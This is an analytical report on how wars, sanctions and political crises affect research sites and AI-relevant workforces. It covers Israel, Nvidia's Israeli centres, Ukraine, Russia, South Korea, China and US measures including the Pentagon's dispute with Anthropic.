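The war gave companies reasons to hire developers elsewhere. The Aaron Institute cites delays from reserve duty, too few flights to reach customers, and periods of escalation that slowed everything down. Israeli start-ups used to send sales staff abroad and keep developers at home, but some now recruit developers in the United States or Portugal, often Israelis who live there. The cybersecurity company Artemis has Israeli founders, many Israeli employees and $70 million in funding, but no development centre in Israel.

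Dror Bin, the Innovation Authority's outgoing chief executive, blames AI for the lost research jobs. He told Calcalist that AI tools reduce the need for bigger development teams and let product managers do work that once required a developer. His agency's report says only that AI may be part of the explanation. Sergei Sumkin, who wrote the Aaron Institute's analysis, thinks it is too early to identify a cause. Companies also added about 15,000 product jobs in 2025, so some of the missing developers may have moved into product roles at the same company.

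Research jobs fell by 3.5% in software and services and rose by 11.9% in hardware. This fits Bin's explanation, since AI tools have changed programming more than most other work. But it does not rule out the war as a cause of the software losses. Bin attributes the growth in hardware partly to defence technology, so the war may have created research jobs there while driving them out of software.

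The strong shekel is another explanation, and possibly a better one. Israeli high-tech companies earn mostly dollars and pay their local staff in shekels. The dollar averaged 3.70 shekels in 2024 and 3.45 in 2025. An engineer on a hypothetical salary of 50,000 shekels a month therefore cost about $13,500 in 2024 and $14,500 in 2025, a 7% increase without a raise. That makes developers in Eastern Europe more attractive whether or not there is a war, and it affects the Israeli centres of American companies in the same way.

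Companies were also moving work abroad long before October 2023. Private Israeli technology companies had 69% of their employees in Israel in January 2019 and 62% in March 2026. The war took up less than two and a half of those seven years, so it cannot explain the whole shift. Bin thinks companies learned from both the pandemic and the war to keep teams in more than one country. The number of high-tech workers leaving Israel for long periods also rose by 42% in the summer of 2023, before the war, and by another 14% in the summer of 2024.

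Multinationals have cut jobs in Israel for reasons other than the war. Meta's layoffs in 2026 included more than 100 employees there, but these were part of about 9,000 worldwide, and a global cut is hard to attribute to the war in Gaza. Other multinationals have arrived, with the Innovation Authority counting 35 new ones in Israel during 2025.

It is harder to detect the loss of centres and teams that companies would have put in Israel but put elsewhere. IATI calls this "invisible damage", and surveys of existing centres cannot measure it. The nearest thing to a measure is the Innovation Authority's estimate that high-tech output in 2025 was about 19 billion shekels, or about 5%, below where it would have been if the growth of 2008 to 2022 had continued. But that period ended with an investment boom, and the industry was already slowing down before the war, so only part of the shortfall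 can be due to the fighting.

### Nvidia's expansion

Nvidia's centres matter most for AI, and they grew throughout the war. Nvidia built its Israeli business largely on Mellanox, a maker of networking chips that it agreed in 2019 to buy for about $7 billion. It had 3,300 employees in Israel, or 13% of its workforce, in February 2024 (Globes, *Nvidia's path to stunning success runs through Israel*), and more than 5,000 in seven research centres there by November 2026 (The Times of Israel, *Jensen Huang's dramatic exit clouds Nvidia's plans to expand its Israel footprint*).

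Nvidia also bought two AI start-ups, Deci and Run:AI, for a combined $1 billion in 2024. Ynet's *Nvidia expands in southern Israel, tripling Be'er Sheva footprint and hiring hundreds* described a large expansion in the south. For most of this time, Hamas held Nvidia engineer Avinatan Or hostage in Gaza.

This growth is less remarkable compared with Nvidia's growth worldwide. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia reported about 42,000 employees, so the 5,000 in Israel were about 12% of the total. Israel's share had therefore stayed about the same or fallen slightly. Nvidia was hiring everywhere because demand for AI chips was enormous, and the war does not seem to have deterred it from hiring in Israel. Some of the new staff came from other multinationals. Calcalist reported that Nvidia was poaching Israeli employees from Intel, which was then cutting a fifth of its workforce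 worldwide. Such moves do not increase the total number of people multinationals employ in Israel.

Nvidia's biggest commitment is still only a plan. In December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed a campus in Kiryat Tivon, near Haifa, with about 10,000 jobs, to be built between 2027 and 2031. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his private life, and The Times of Israel reported doubts about whether the campus would go ahead without him. Tal Aspir of the consulting firm BDO disagreed, arguing that Nvidia's networking products depend so heavily on its Israeli engineers that no successor would have much reason to disrupt their work.

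Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later, i24NEWS reported in *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO; shares surge 33%* (2026), so it never had to find out whether the campus would go ahead without him. The scare came from the possibility that a plan for 10,000 jobs depended on one person's enthusiasm, not from missiles or reservists. Aspir's suggested test, whether the campus stays on schedule, is still the right one because construction has not begun.

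A week after Huang's return, on 30 November, Nvidia (2026) announced that four partners, Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI, would install more than 200,000 of its AI chips in Israeli data centres, in phases through 2030. ABC News' *Nvidia and others unveil plans for AI factory build-out in Israel* (2026) reported that Israel has about 25 data centres, with another 20 planned or under construction. Even allowing for the speed of the new chips, Israel will still have only a small share of the AI chips in use in data centres, which were equivalent to about 17 million H100s at the end of 2025.

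The build-out is a sign that investors expect Israel to be a reasonable place for expensive equipment. It carries a different risk from the research centres, whose engineers can work from home or from another country for a month. A data centre has to operate where it is built, and all of Israel is within range of missiles like the ones that hit the Weizmann Institute.

### How a small absence can delay a large product

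Suppose a company has 13% of its staff at one centre, as Nvidia did in early 2024, and a quarter of them are absent. The company is then missing

0.13 × 0.25 = 0.0325

or about 3% of its people. With 10% absent, the average in October 2023, it would be missing 1.3%. A large company loses more than that to holidays every August.

This calculation assumes that the missing people are spread evenly across the company's work, or that colleagues elsewhere can fill in for them. Neither is true at Nvidia. Its newest platform, Rubin, combines six chips, and Bet Levi and Schweiger (2026), in *Israeli engineers drive Nvidia's breakthrough AI platform launch*, credited the Israeli centres with four of them. Calcalist's *Nvidia leans on Israeli R&D in new Rubin AI platform* reported more cautiously that several of the chips had come from Israel or had heavily involved engineers there.

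Even by the lower estimate, Israel is essential to the product. Training a large model takes thousands of processors working together, and they spend much of their time exchanging data. Nvidia develops its networking chips largely in the northern town of Yokneam, and Globes' *Nvidia's advantage is in connectivity born in Israel* compares them to a highway that prevents bottlenecks between processors. Without new networking chips, even a cluster with excellent processors would leave much of its capacity idle.

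A hypothetical schedule shows what this does to the 3%. A team of 100 engineers in Israel has a year of work left on one of the six chips, and a quarter of the team is away for three months. If the other 75 do three-quarters of the normal work, the team does two and a quarter months' work in that time and finishes about three weeks late. If the absentees include the only two people who understand some part of the design, work on that part stops, and the chip could be three months late. The platform has to wait for that chip even if the other five are ready on time.

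A company missing 3% of its staff would then be three months late with its main product. Nvidia now aims to release a new platform every year, which leaves little room to absorb a delay. The exposure formula should use the centre's share of the product, which is close to 100% if the product cannot ship without the centre's work.

Revenue also gives some idea of how much depends on networking. In the quarter to April 2026 Nvidia earned $14.8 billion from data-centre networking, 18% of its total revenue, while Israel had 12% of its staff. The comparison is crude. The sum at stake could be smaller, because not all of that networking revenue comes from Israeli designs, or much larger, because some customers would not buy the processors without the network. Nvidia (2026) warned in its quarterly filing that a shortage of any one component can have a broader effect on revenue, because customers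 buy its products as part of a complex data centre. The warning was about supplies, but a late design would cause the same problem.

A real delay would probably be milder than the invented one. Managers would move people from less urgent work to the late chip, and they could ask engineers in California to take over some of the testing. The old platform also stays on sale, so a late replacement postpones an improvement without cutting off the supply of chips.

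The best test so far is Nvidia's Rubin platform, which the company developed largely during the war. In May 2026, two months after the Innovation Authority found that half of its survey respondents were missing more than a quarter of their staff, Nvidia still expected to start shipping Rubin in the second half of its financial year, between late July 2026 and January 2027. So the call-ups did not derail the platform. Outsiders would have no way to notice a delay of a few weeks, though, and Nvidia would have little reason to disclose one. Such a delay would have held up new compute for every frontier developer waiting for Rubin, including those whose own staff and data centres were nowhere near the war.

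## What did the war in Ukraine do to researchers and technology companies on both sides?

Most Israeli reservists were back at work within months. Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale invasion since February 2022, and the men it calls up generally serve with no fixed end date. Unlike Israel's case, this war also allows a comparison between Ukraine, which has been under bombardment throughout, and Russia, which saw far less damage at home but lost much of its contact with Western companies and universities.

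Both countries lost researchers. Nearly a fifth of Ukraine's scientists had left the country by late 2022, but its technology companies stayed and exported more in the first year of the war than in the year before. In Russia, Western companies closed their research centres. By November 2022, at least one in nine of Russia's most active open-source developers had moved abroad, four times the rate in neighbouring countries.

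### Ukrainian companies kept exporting

Ukraine's technology companies mostly write software for foreign customers, so exports are the best measure of their output. UNN's *Ukrainian IT sector surpassed last year's figures but lags behind pre-war levels* put exports at $5.97 billion for the first 11 months of 2025, 3% less than in the same months of 2021 and almost 10% less than in 2022. Those percentages imply that exports grew about 7% in the year of the invasion.

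Ukraine's IT exports declined later, dropping to $6.45 billion by 2024 before rising 3.3% to $6.66 billion in 2025, according to central bank figures in *Gradual Market Stabilization* (2026) by Lviv IT Cluster, an association of technology companies in western Ukraine. The recovery has continued slowly in 2026. Minfin's *$4,46 млрд від експорту* (2026) reported exports of $4.46 billion for the year as of early October, presumably covering January to August. Minfin's *Україна заробила понад $5 млрд на ІТ-експорті* (2026) then reported $552 million for September, which would bring the nine-month total to about $5.0 billion, up from $4.9 billion a year earlier.

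Minfin's *Українське ІТ змінюється через війну* (2026) noted that Ukraine's IT industry used to grow by 20% to 30% a year and has not returned to that pace. If exports had kept growing by 20% a year from about $7 billion in 2021, they would have passed $14 billion in 2025, more than double the actual figure. The war can account for only part of that gap, because demand for outsourced software weakened worldwide in 2023 and few industries keep growing by 20% a year. But a company can deliver all its existing work in wartime and still lose years of growth because customers never offer it new contracts, and those missing contracts don't appear in export figures.

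To keep working, companies moved staff in the first weeks from Kyiv and Kharkiv to Lviv and other western cities, or abroad. This was much easier than moving a laboratory, because developers needed little more than a laptop and an internet connection. When Russia began attacking the power grid in October 2022, companies bought generators, batteries and satellite internet terminals.

The government also lets employers that it classes as critical to the economy exempt some of their staff from military service, normally up to half of those who are liable. Technology companies can qualify through Diia.City, a special legal and tax regime that had 3,095 member companies with more than 130,000 specialists by December 2025. The state has a strong reason to exempt technology workers, since computer services bring in about an eighth of Ukraine's export earnings.

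Mobilization has reached most Ukrainian technology companies. Lviv IT Cluster's *Ukrainian Tech Industry in the Fourth Year of the War* (2025) found that 75% of the companies it surveyed had staff in the armed forces, up from the 67.6% that CodeUA (2024) reported a year earlier. Neither figure measures how many employees are serving, because a company with one absent engineer counts the same as a company with fifty. Many employers hold jobs open for those serving and pay them a fixed sum or part of their lost income.

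Ukraine's total technology workforce has hardly changed. Lviv IT Cluster counted 303,000 Ukrainian technology specialists in 2025, of whom 245,000 lived in Ukraine and 58,000 abroad. The number in Ukraine rose by 2.9% in a year, while the number abroad fell by about a tenth. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine's IT market reaches $7.85 bln, with 2,200 active companies* (April 2026) cited a government figure of more than 305,000. These counts come from an industry association and a ministry that both want to show resilience, and the association's survey left out occupied territory and areas of active fighting.

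UBN (2025), a Ukrainian business news service, reported that the 50 largest technology companies lost about 20,000 specialists in Ukraine over three years: 7,000 in the first year, 10,700 in the second and 2,400 in the third. EPAM, a large outsourcing company, cut its Ukrainian workforce by 31%. UBN attributed the whole loss to relocation abroad, which is hard to believe because the worst year coincided with the worldwide slump. Some of these people presumably joined smaller Ukrainian companies or the army.

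The workforce is also ageing quickly. The average specialist was 30.9 years old in 2023 and 32.8 in 2025, about the increase one would expect if almost nobody had joined or left the industry. The surveys had different samples, so the shift could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with companies protecting their experienced engineers and hiring few beginners. That would leave companies in Ukraine short of senior engineers later.

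More than 31% of Ukrainian IT companies made a loss in 2025, with small ones worst affected, according to Delo.ua's *Майже третина українських ІТ-компаній завершила 2025 рік зі збитками*. But the war also created demand for military work, and some research shifted to it, as in Israel. Delo.ua's *Бум DefTech та криза Front-end* described a growing number of vacancies in defence technology and hardware in the first half of 2026, and record competition for jobs building websites and mobile apps.

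### Ukrainian scientists lost more time than buildings

The war disrupted universities more than software companies. Researchers surveyed 2,559 Ukrainian scientists between September and December 2022 and weighted the answers to match the country's scientific workforce. They estimated that 18.5% had left Ukraine, about the same share as in the general population. Those who did the most research were more likely to leave. Among the scientists who stayed, about 15% had left academia, 23.5% had lost access to something essential to their research, and about a fifth could no longer reach their institution's original site.

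The average Ukrainian scientist's research time fell from 13 hours a week to about 10, which cut the country's research capacity, measured in hours, by about a fifth. The quality of the remaining hours may have fallen too. One scientist wrote that blackouts and bombing had almost completely stopped a set of complex optical experiments, while others said they had turned to writing papers as an escape.

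The researchers also estimated how much of the loss would be permanent. They assumed that half of the scientists who had stayed in Ukraine but given up research, 11% of those who stayed by their narrower count, would never return to it. They added the emigrants who did not plan to come back, about 2.5% of all scientists:

0.5 × 0.11 × 0.815 + 0.025 ≈ 0.07

That is 7% of Ukraine's pre-war scientists. The first term depends on a guess about people's future careers, and the second on intentions stated in the first year of a long war. Only 14% of the emigrants had a long-term academic contract abroad at the time, which could mean many would go home or many would leave science.

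Publication records show much less emigration. Ganguli and Waldinger looked up 535 of the most productive scientists at Ukraine's top 100 universities and found that only 5.4% had published with a foreign affiliation by 2023. Among 58,139 researchers with a profile on ORCID, an online register of scientists, 0.2% had changed to a foreign affiliation by October 2022. Ukraine's science ministry estimated that 10% had left.

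Estimates of the share of scientists who left Ukraine range from 0.2% to 18.5% because each method detects a different stage of leaving. A scientist can flee in March, answer a survey in October, publish from a foreign university the next year and never update an online profile. Many emigrants also kept their Ukrainian posts and went on listing them on their publications. The survey therefore probably gives the best estimate of where scientists were in late 2022, although those with time and an internet connection may have been more likely to answer.

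The same lag affected the estimate of lost output. In a May 2023 draft, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, put the fall in Ukrainian papers between 2021 and 2022 at 20–30%. Their July version put it at about 10%. The main reason seems to be that the Web of Science, the database they used, was still adding papers from 2022. But the counts for the top 100 universities show that this was not the only reason:

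| Draft | Papers in 2021 | Papers in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 9,163 | 7,620 | −17% |
| July 2023 | 8,709 | 7,857 | −10% |

Late additions can explain why the 2022 figure rose, but not why the 2021 figure fell by 454, so Ganguli and Waldinger must also have changed how they collected or counted the papers. They warn that the actual fall for 2022 may be somewhat smaller still, but that the longer-run fall is probably larger, because papers published in 2022 often report work that scientists finished before the invasion.

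Of the top 100 universities, 22 had suffered significant damage, yet their output fell no more than that of the others. Ganguli and Waldinger conclude that the loss of people and broken collaborations caused most of the harm. This agrees with Waldinger's finding for wartime Germany, but the evidence is weaker because one year is too short for the destruction of a laboratory to affect journal publications. The comparison also misses physical damage that affected all the universities. A university with intact buildings but no electricity counts as undamaged, and by January 2023 Russia had reportedly damaged 40% of Ukraine's energy system.

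Collaboration between Ukrainian and Russian researchers fell much faster than their output. Among Ukrainian papers with foreign co-authors, the share with a Russian co-author fell by more than 40% in 2022, while the share with a Western European co-author stayed almost constant.

### Developers leaving Russia

Far fewer people have counted the researchers who left Russia. The best early evidence comes from GitHub, the largest website where programmers build open-source software together. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) began with a census of about 1.1 million developers who had each made at least 100 code contributions in 2019 and 2020. In February 2021, a year before the invasion, that census had identified where about half of them were. Wachs rechecked the profiles of about 45,000 developers in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and ten other countries in the region in June 2022 and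 again on 8 November. The table gives the November results.

| Home in February 2021 | Developers | Lists a new country | Location missing or invalid | Account deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 11.1% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 16.8% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Ten comparison countries | 19,808 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Some developers move in any year, so the 2.8% who moved in the comparison countries is a rough estimate of how many Russian developers would have moved without the war. Subtracting it leaves about 8% who moved because of the war. If everyone who hid a location or deleted an account beyond the normal rate had also left, the figure would be about 20%. Neither extreme is likely. Wachs points out that some who hid their location may have left without settling anywhere, while others may have hidden it because "Moscow" on a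 profile put off foreign clients. For the same reason, some who listed a new country may never have moved.

The study has no earlier snapshot to show how many Russians were already leaving before February 2022. This gap matters even more for Belarus, where repression after the 2020 election had already been driving people out for over a year.

Developers who left Russia had been more active than those who stayed. They averaged 418 code contributions in the two years before the census, against 301, and had 3.6 collaborators within Russia, against 1.4. They were 11% of the developers but accounted for a fifth of Russia's collaborations with other countries. Wachs also found that removing them from a map of who worked with whom broke the network into smaller pieces than removing random groups of the same size did in 1,000 trials. Russia therefore lost more than 11% of its capacity when they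 left, much as Germany lost a disproportionate share of its capacity when its star scientists left.

Russian and Belarusian developers who moved to small countries nearby increased the number of active GitHub developers by 94% in Georgia, 60% in Cyprus and 42% in Armenia. The absolute numbers were small, though. Georgia had 180 such developers and gained 169. More Russian developers went to the United States (206) than to any other country. Developers were far more likely than chance would predict to choose a country where they already had a collaborator.

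### Western companies close their Russian research centres

Some of these developers moved because their employers did. Intel suspended all its business in Russia in April 2022, when it had about 1,200 employees there, many of them engineers in Nizhny Novgorod. JetBrains, a Czech company that makes programming tools used worldwide, had much of its research staff in St Petersburg. It suspended development work in Russia in March 2022, closed its offices there and moved staff to countries including Cyprus, Serbia and Armenia.

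Nvidia stopped shipping products to Russia in March 2022 but kept paying its Russian staff. In October it ended all activity there and offered every employee a job in another country.

Sanctions and reputational risk, not missiles, caused these closures. Sanctions restricted what the companies could sell, ship and pay for in Russia, and staying would have damaged their reputation with customers and staff elsewhere. A research centre can in theory keep working after its parent company stops selling in the country, but in practice it needs software licences, equipment, salaries from abroad and managers who can visit.

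On 21 September 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered the call-up of 300,000 reservists, and many men left for Georgia, Kazakhstan and other countries within days. The defence ministry soon exempted graduates working for accredited technology companies, and the government had already offered the industry tax breaks. The exemption did little for freelancers, and engineers whose foreign employer was winding down could not rely on it for long. Nvidia withdrew from Russia about two weeks after the order.

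Wachs's two snapshots give some idea of how much mobilization added to departures. The share of Russian developers listing a new country rose from 7.4% in June to 11.1% in November, or by about 575 people, while the comparison figure rose by only half a percentage point. Some of the increase reflects moves made in the spring, because the mobilization order came about two-thirds of the way through that period and people often update a profile months after moving. The November snapshot may also miss men who fled in late September but had not updated their profiles by 8 November. The share who hid their location had already reached 11.3% in June, so most of the rise in hidden locations came before the call-up.

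By the end of 2022, the Russian state estimated that up to 10% of the country's IT specialists had left. That is close to Wachs's figure for confirmed moves, but the two figures cover different groups, neither of them mainly AI researchers.

### Scholars on both sides

*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) tracks scholars from Ukraine and Russia through their publications between 2000 and 2023, using OpenAlex, a free index of research. In 2023, more than 1,600 scholars permanently left Ukraine and more than 5,500 left Russia. Departures from both countries had been accelerating since Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and rose visibly from about 2020, so the 2022 invasion sped up an existing trend.

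Ding counts scholars as departed only if every paper they published from 2014 onward carries a foreign affiliation. Taken literally, this excludes a physicist who published from Kyiv in 2019 and from Berlin in 2023. It would also exclude most of the scholars the invasion displaced, so the real number of departures is probably much higher.

Ding also used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the years before an event and estimates how far the figures then jump and how much the trend steepens. For Ukraine, the estimates are a jump of 1,120 scholars in 2022 and a steepening of 2,909 a year. Together they would put departures in 2023 about 6,900 above the earlier trend, which cannot be right if the count for that year was around 1,600. The model also estimated both effects from only two years of data after the invasion, so the simple counts are a safer guide.

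The number of scholars still publishing at home fell by 13,000 in Ukraine and by more than 60,000 in Russia between 2021 and 2023, about 6% and 7% of each country's scholars in Ding's data. Russia's loss is surprisingly large, given that its universities were mostly out of range. Sanctions might explain it, since they cut Russian laboratories off from equipment, reagents, software and some journals. Or OpenAlex may not yet have included all the 2023 papers from either country, the same problem that misled Ganguli and Waldinger at first.

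Researchers' ability to continue their work depended on the equipment they needed. Scholars who left Ukraine or Russia published more in particle physics, where teams from many countries share a few giant machines, and less in parts of medicine and materials science that rely on particular patients or laboratories. Scholars who stayed in Ukraine turned toward economic recovery, education and farming. AI research is probably closer to particle physics in this respect, because a researcher in Yerevan can use a data centre in Finland if someone gives them access to enough compute.

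### Who was free to leave

Broadly, the invasion drove people out of Ukraine while companies stayed, and sanctions drove companies out of Russia and people followed. Border rules strongly influenced this pattern. Ukraine barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, and men make up about 90% of open-source developers by common estimates. Only 4.2% of Ukraine's developers listed a new country, compared with 2.8% in the comparison countries. Women made up 55% of Ukraine's scientists and about 74% of the scientists who left.

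Russia kept its borders mostly open, even during the mobilization. If it had closed them, Western companies could still have shut their Russian centres, but many of the staff would have had to stay in Russia. Ukraine's software companies might well have lost the people who kept exports up in 2022 if the government had let everyone leave. A government at war can therefore strongly influence whether a research site loses its staff.

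Some of the Ukrainian men barred from leaving the country are in the army, and Ukraine's exemptions from mobilization cover only part of a company's staff. A frontier AI developer with a laboratory in an invaded country might therefore be unable to evacuate some of its best researchers or count on having them at work. In a sanctioned country, it would probably lose the site but could keep many of the people if it acted before the border closed and had somewhere to put them.

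In 2024, the Dutch parent company of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, sold the Russian business to Russian investors. It kept a few international units, with many engineers who had left Russia. The company renamed itself Nebius and now rents out AI computing capacity. It is one of the four partners that will install Nvidia's chips in Israel.

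## What can political instability do to research sites without a war?

Governments can also disrupt research in peacetime by alarming investors, closing a border or turning against a company. Since 2023 this has happened in Israel, South Korea, China and the United States.

Political instability without a war has mostly done less damage than the people affected predicted, and parliaments and courts have undone some of it. In March 2023, 42% of Israeli technology companies were considering moving their registration abroad, but by July only 8% had acted. South Korea's martial law lasted six hours, and the country's industrial output rose that month. American courts have blocked a $100,000 visa fee and most of the measures against the AI developer Anthropic. The exception is China's limits on travel by AI researchers, which Beijing has kept extending.

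### Israel's judicial overhaul

In January 2023 the Israeli government proposed laws that would weaken the Supreme Court and give politicians more say in choosing judges. Mass protests followed, and many technology companies opposed the plan. On 22 and 23 March, Start-Up Nation Central's *Israeli high-tech ecosystem survey* (2023) asked company heads and investors how they would respond. The organization, a non-profit that promotes the industry, ran a second survey in July, the *Start Up Nation Central innovation ecosystem survey* (2023). Together, the two surveys allow a rare comparison of what companies were considering with what they did.

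| Step | Planning or considering it, March | Had done it by July | Intended it in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cash abroad | 46% | 22% | 31% |
| Moving registration or headquarters abroad | 42% | 8% | 29% |
| Moving employees abroad | 27% | not asked | 21% |

About half as many companies had moved money as had planned to, and about a fifth as many had moved their headquarters as had considered it. But four months is a short time to move a company, and some may have waited because the prime minister suspended the legislation on 27 March, four days after the first survey closed. The two surveys also reached different samples. Response rates were only 14% in March and about 10% in July, and people who were angry about the overhaul had more reason to reply.

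Start-Up Nation Central led its July results with a more alarming figure, that 68% of companies had begun taking active steps. That figure must include steps other than moving cash (22%), laying off staff (19%) and moving headquarters (8%), which add up to only 49% even if no company did more than one. The worldwide slump in technology investment is an obvious alternative explanation for the layoffs.

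Multinationals probably did not cut research as much as their managers predicted in March. Of the 67 managers of multinational centres who replied, 27% expected their company to cut spending on research staff and budgets by more than half, and 12% expected a complete halt. The July survey left multinationals out, so nobody followed up with these managers. But the number of research employees in Israeli high-tech did not fall until 2025, and it would probably have fallen much sooner if a quarter of the multinationals had halved their research.

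Funding was affected more than research. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Macro Indices Show a Moderate Increase*, the sector's output, exports and employment all grew in 2023, while funding for start-ups fell by about 55%. The overhaul can explain only part of that decline, which began in early 2022 and continued into the last quarter of 2023, when the war with Hamas started. In July, 65% of investors thought the American venture-capital market was recovering or would be within six months, but only 12% thought so of Israel's, which is the best sign that the overhaul explains some of the decline.

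Asia Business Outlook's *Israeli tech startups increasingly registering themselves in USA, says IIA* reported that as many as 80% of new Israeli start-ups in 2023 had incorporated in the US state of Delaware, up from 20% in 2022. The Innovation Authority, which produced the figure, did not say how many companies it had asked. Some founders told Calcalist that the choice was commercial, because American investors prefer American companies.

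A start-up can register in Delaware and keep all its engineers in Tel Aviv, so this shift moved more legal ownership and future tax revenue than research. People also left, in growing numbers even before the war.

The overhaul largely stalled. Parliament passed one part of it in late July 2023, and the Supreme Court struck that law down the following January. Avi Hasson, Start-Up Nation Central's chief executive, had warned that foreign registrations would be hard to reverse. This is plausible because moving a company back costs money and brings little benefit. It is impossible to know whether the people who left would have returned, since the country was at war by then.

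### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea had much more at stake for AI. AMRO (2026), an organization that monitors Asian economies, estimates that Samsung and SK Hynix supply roughly three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Both companies are also leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, the country's first since 1980. The National Assembly voted against it overnight, and Yoon lifted it at 4:30 a.m., according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. Samsung, SK and LG held emergency meetings. The Korea Times' *Korean businesses concerned about impact of political unrest* (2024) described the main fears as volatile exchange rates, nervous foreigners and inconsistent policy, none of which would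 stop a fab from operating.

South Korean factories seem to have kept running. ING's *Korea*, a note on the December figures, reported that industrial production rose 4.6% from November, more than forecasters had expected. Business and consumer confidence had fallen sharply, but consumption suffered more than production or investment. A small loss at one chipmaker might not show up in a national monthly figure, but a serious one probably would, because so much of the country's industry depends on chips.

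Yoon's martial-law decree in December 2024 was a mild test. It ended before most of the day shift would have arrived, so there was no time for strikes, curfews or roadblocks to keep engineers at home. The political crisis continued with Yoon's impeachment later that month (Congressional Research Service, *South Korean Political Crisis*, 2024), but a dispute between politicians and courts does not stop people from going to work. South Korea makes an enormous share of the world's memory chips, yet the episode caused almost no disruption. A martial-law government that lasted for months, or that faced a general strike, could have done far more damage, but this episode is little help in estimating how much.

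### China limits who can leave

Chinese authorities have been restricting foreign travel by AI researchers since at least early 2025. DeepSeek's staff began surrendering their passports that March, soon after the company's R1 model made it famous, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. At about the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, or that the US might detain executives to gain leverage.

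Bloomberg reported a much wider policy in May 2026, under which China now requires people who work on advanced AI and whom it considers strategically important to get official approval before travelling abroad. They include founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China had long applied similar rules to nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and the heads of state-owned companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. Formal regulations on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July also restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

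Most of the evidence on these limits comes from a few news reports, none of which gives the number of people affected. An article by heise online, *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*, said it was unclear how far the measures extended within the industry. A requirement to seek approval could mean a week's paperwork before a conference or a permanent ban, depending on how officials apply it. The surrendered passports are the strongest evidence that the policy has changed what people can do.

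The travel limits probably do little immediate harm to Chinese laboratories. Their researchers can keep working, and many of DeepSeek's had never worked or studied abroad. The harm is likely to come later, as researchers who cannot travel lose informal contact with foreign colleagues. Chinese developers may also be unable to staff research centres in other countries with their own people.

The policy could also backfire, as heise online pointed out. For example, it could discourage people from going home. Someone in Yang Zhilin's position before he founded Moonshot AI would now have to consider that returning might mean giving up the freedom to leave again. Keeping a few hundred researchers in the country could therefore deter some of those China most wants back, though there is no data yet to settle this.

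### A $100,000 fee to enter the United States

The US has made it harder for foreign researchers to enter. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, and an appeals court refused on 24 July to suspend that ruling (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

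Trump extended the $100,000 H-1B fee order in September while the litigation continued (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The Department of Homeland Security also proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process, with public comments open until 24 September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). The original proclamation skipped public comment, so the proposed rule removes one ground for a legal challenge. The courts have reversed the fee, but an employer planning its 2027 hiring cannot count on that lasting.

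American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 69% of the researchers based in the United States had earned their first degree in another country. The share born abroad is probably slightly higher, since more foreigners go to college in America than Americans go to college elsewhere.

But frontier developers can afford the fee. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* put Anthropic's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $47 billion by June 2026. If the company hired a hypothetical and rather high 500 researchers on new visas in a year, the fees would total $50 million, or about 0.1% of that revenue. The fee would be a much heavier burden for a start-up with ten employees. For a frontier developer, the greater risk is that researchers choose another country because they doubt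 they or their families will be able to stay.

There is no good data on how many AI researchers the fee kept out or how companies responded. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been expanding in London, perhaps because they expect trouble bringing people to San Francisco, but they have been growing nearly everywhere, so the visa rules may have had nothing to do with it.

The American and Chinese restrictions both mainly affect future arrivals, by making it harder for Chinese researchers to move to the US. Most of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in the US, and a fee on new visas gives settled people no reason to leave. If the next generation of Chinese researchers stays at home, American laboratories will lose people gradually as fewer of them apply, without a sharp drop in any single year.

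### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government tried to cut off Anthropic, one of the country's leading frontier developers. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of it undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

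Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. That afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

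Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Their main agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $14 billion, by Particle News' figures. Hegseth's boycott was far more dangerous. Taken literally, it covered Amazon and Google, which sell services to the military and also supply Anthropic with compute. A frontier developer cannot train or run its models without a cloud provider, so an official could in principle have stopped Anthropic's research with a social media post, without touching its offices or staff.

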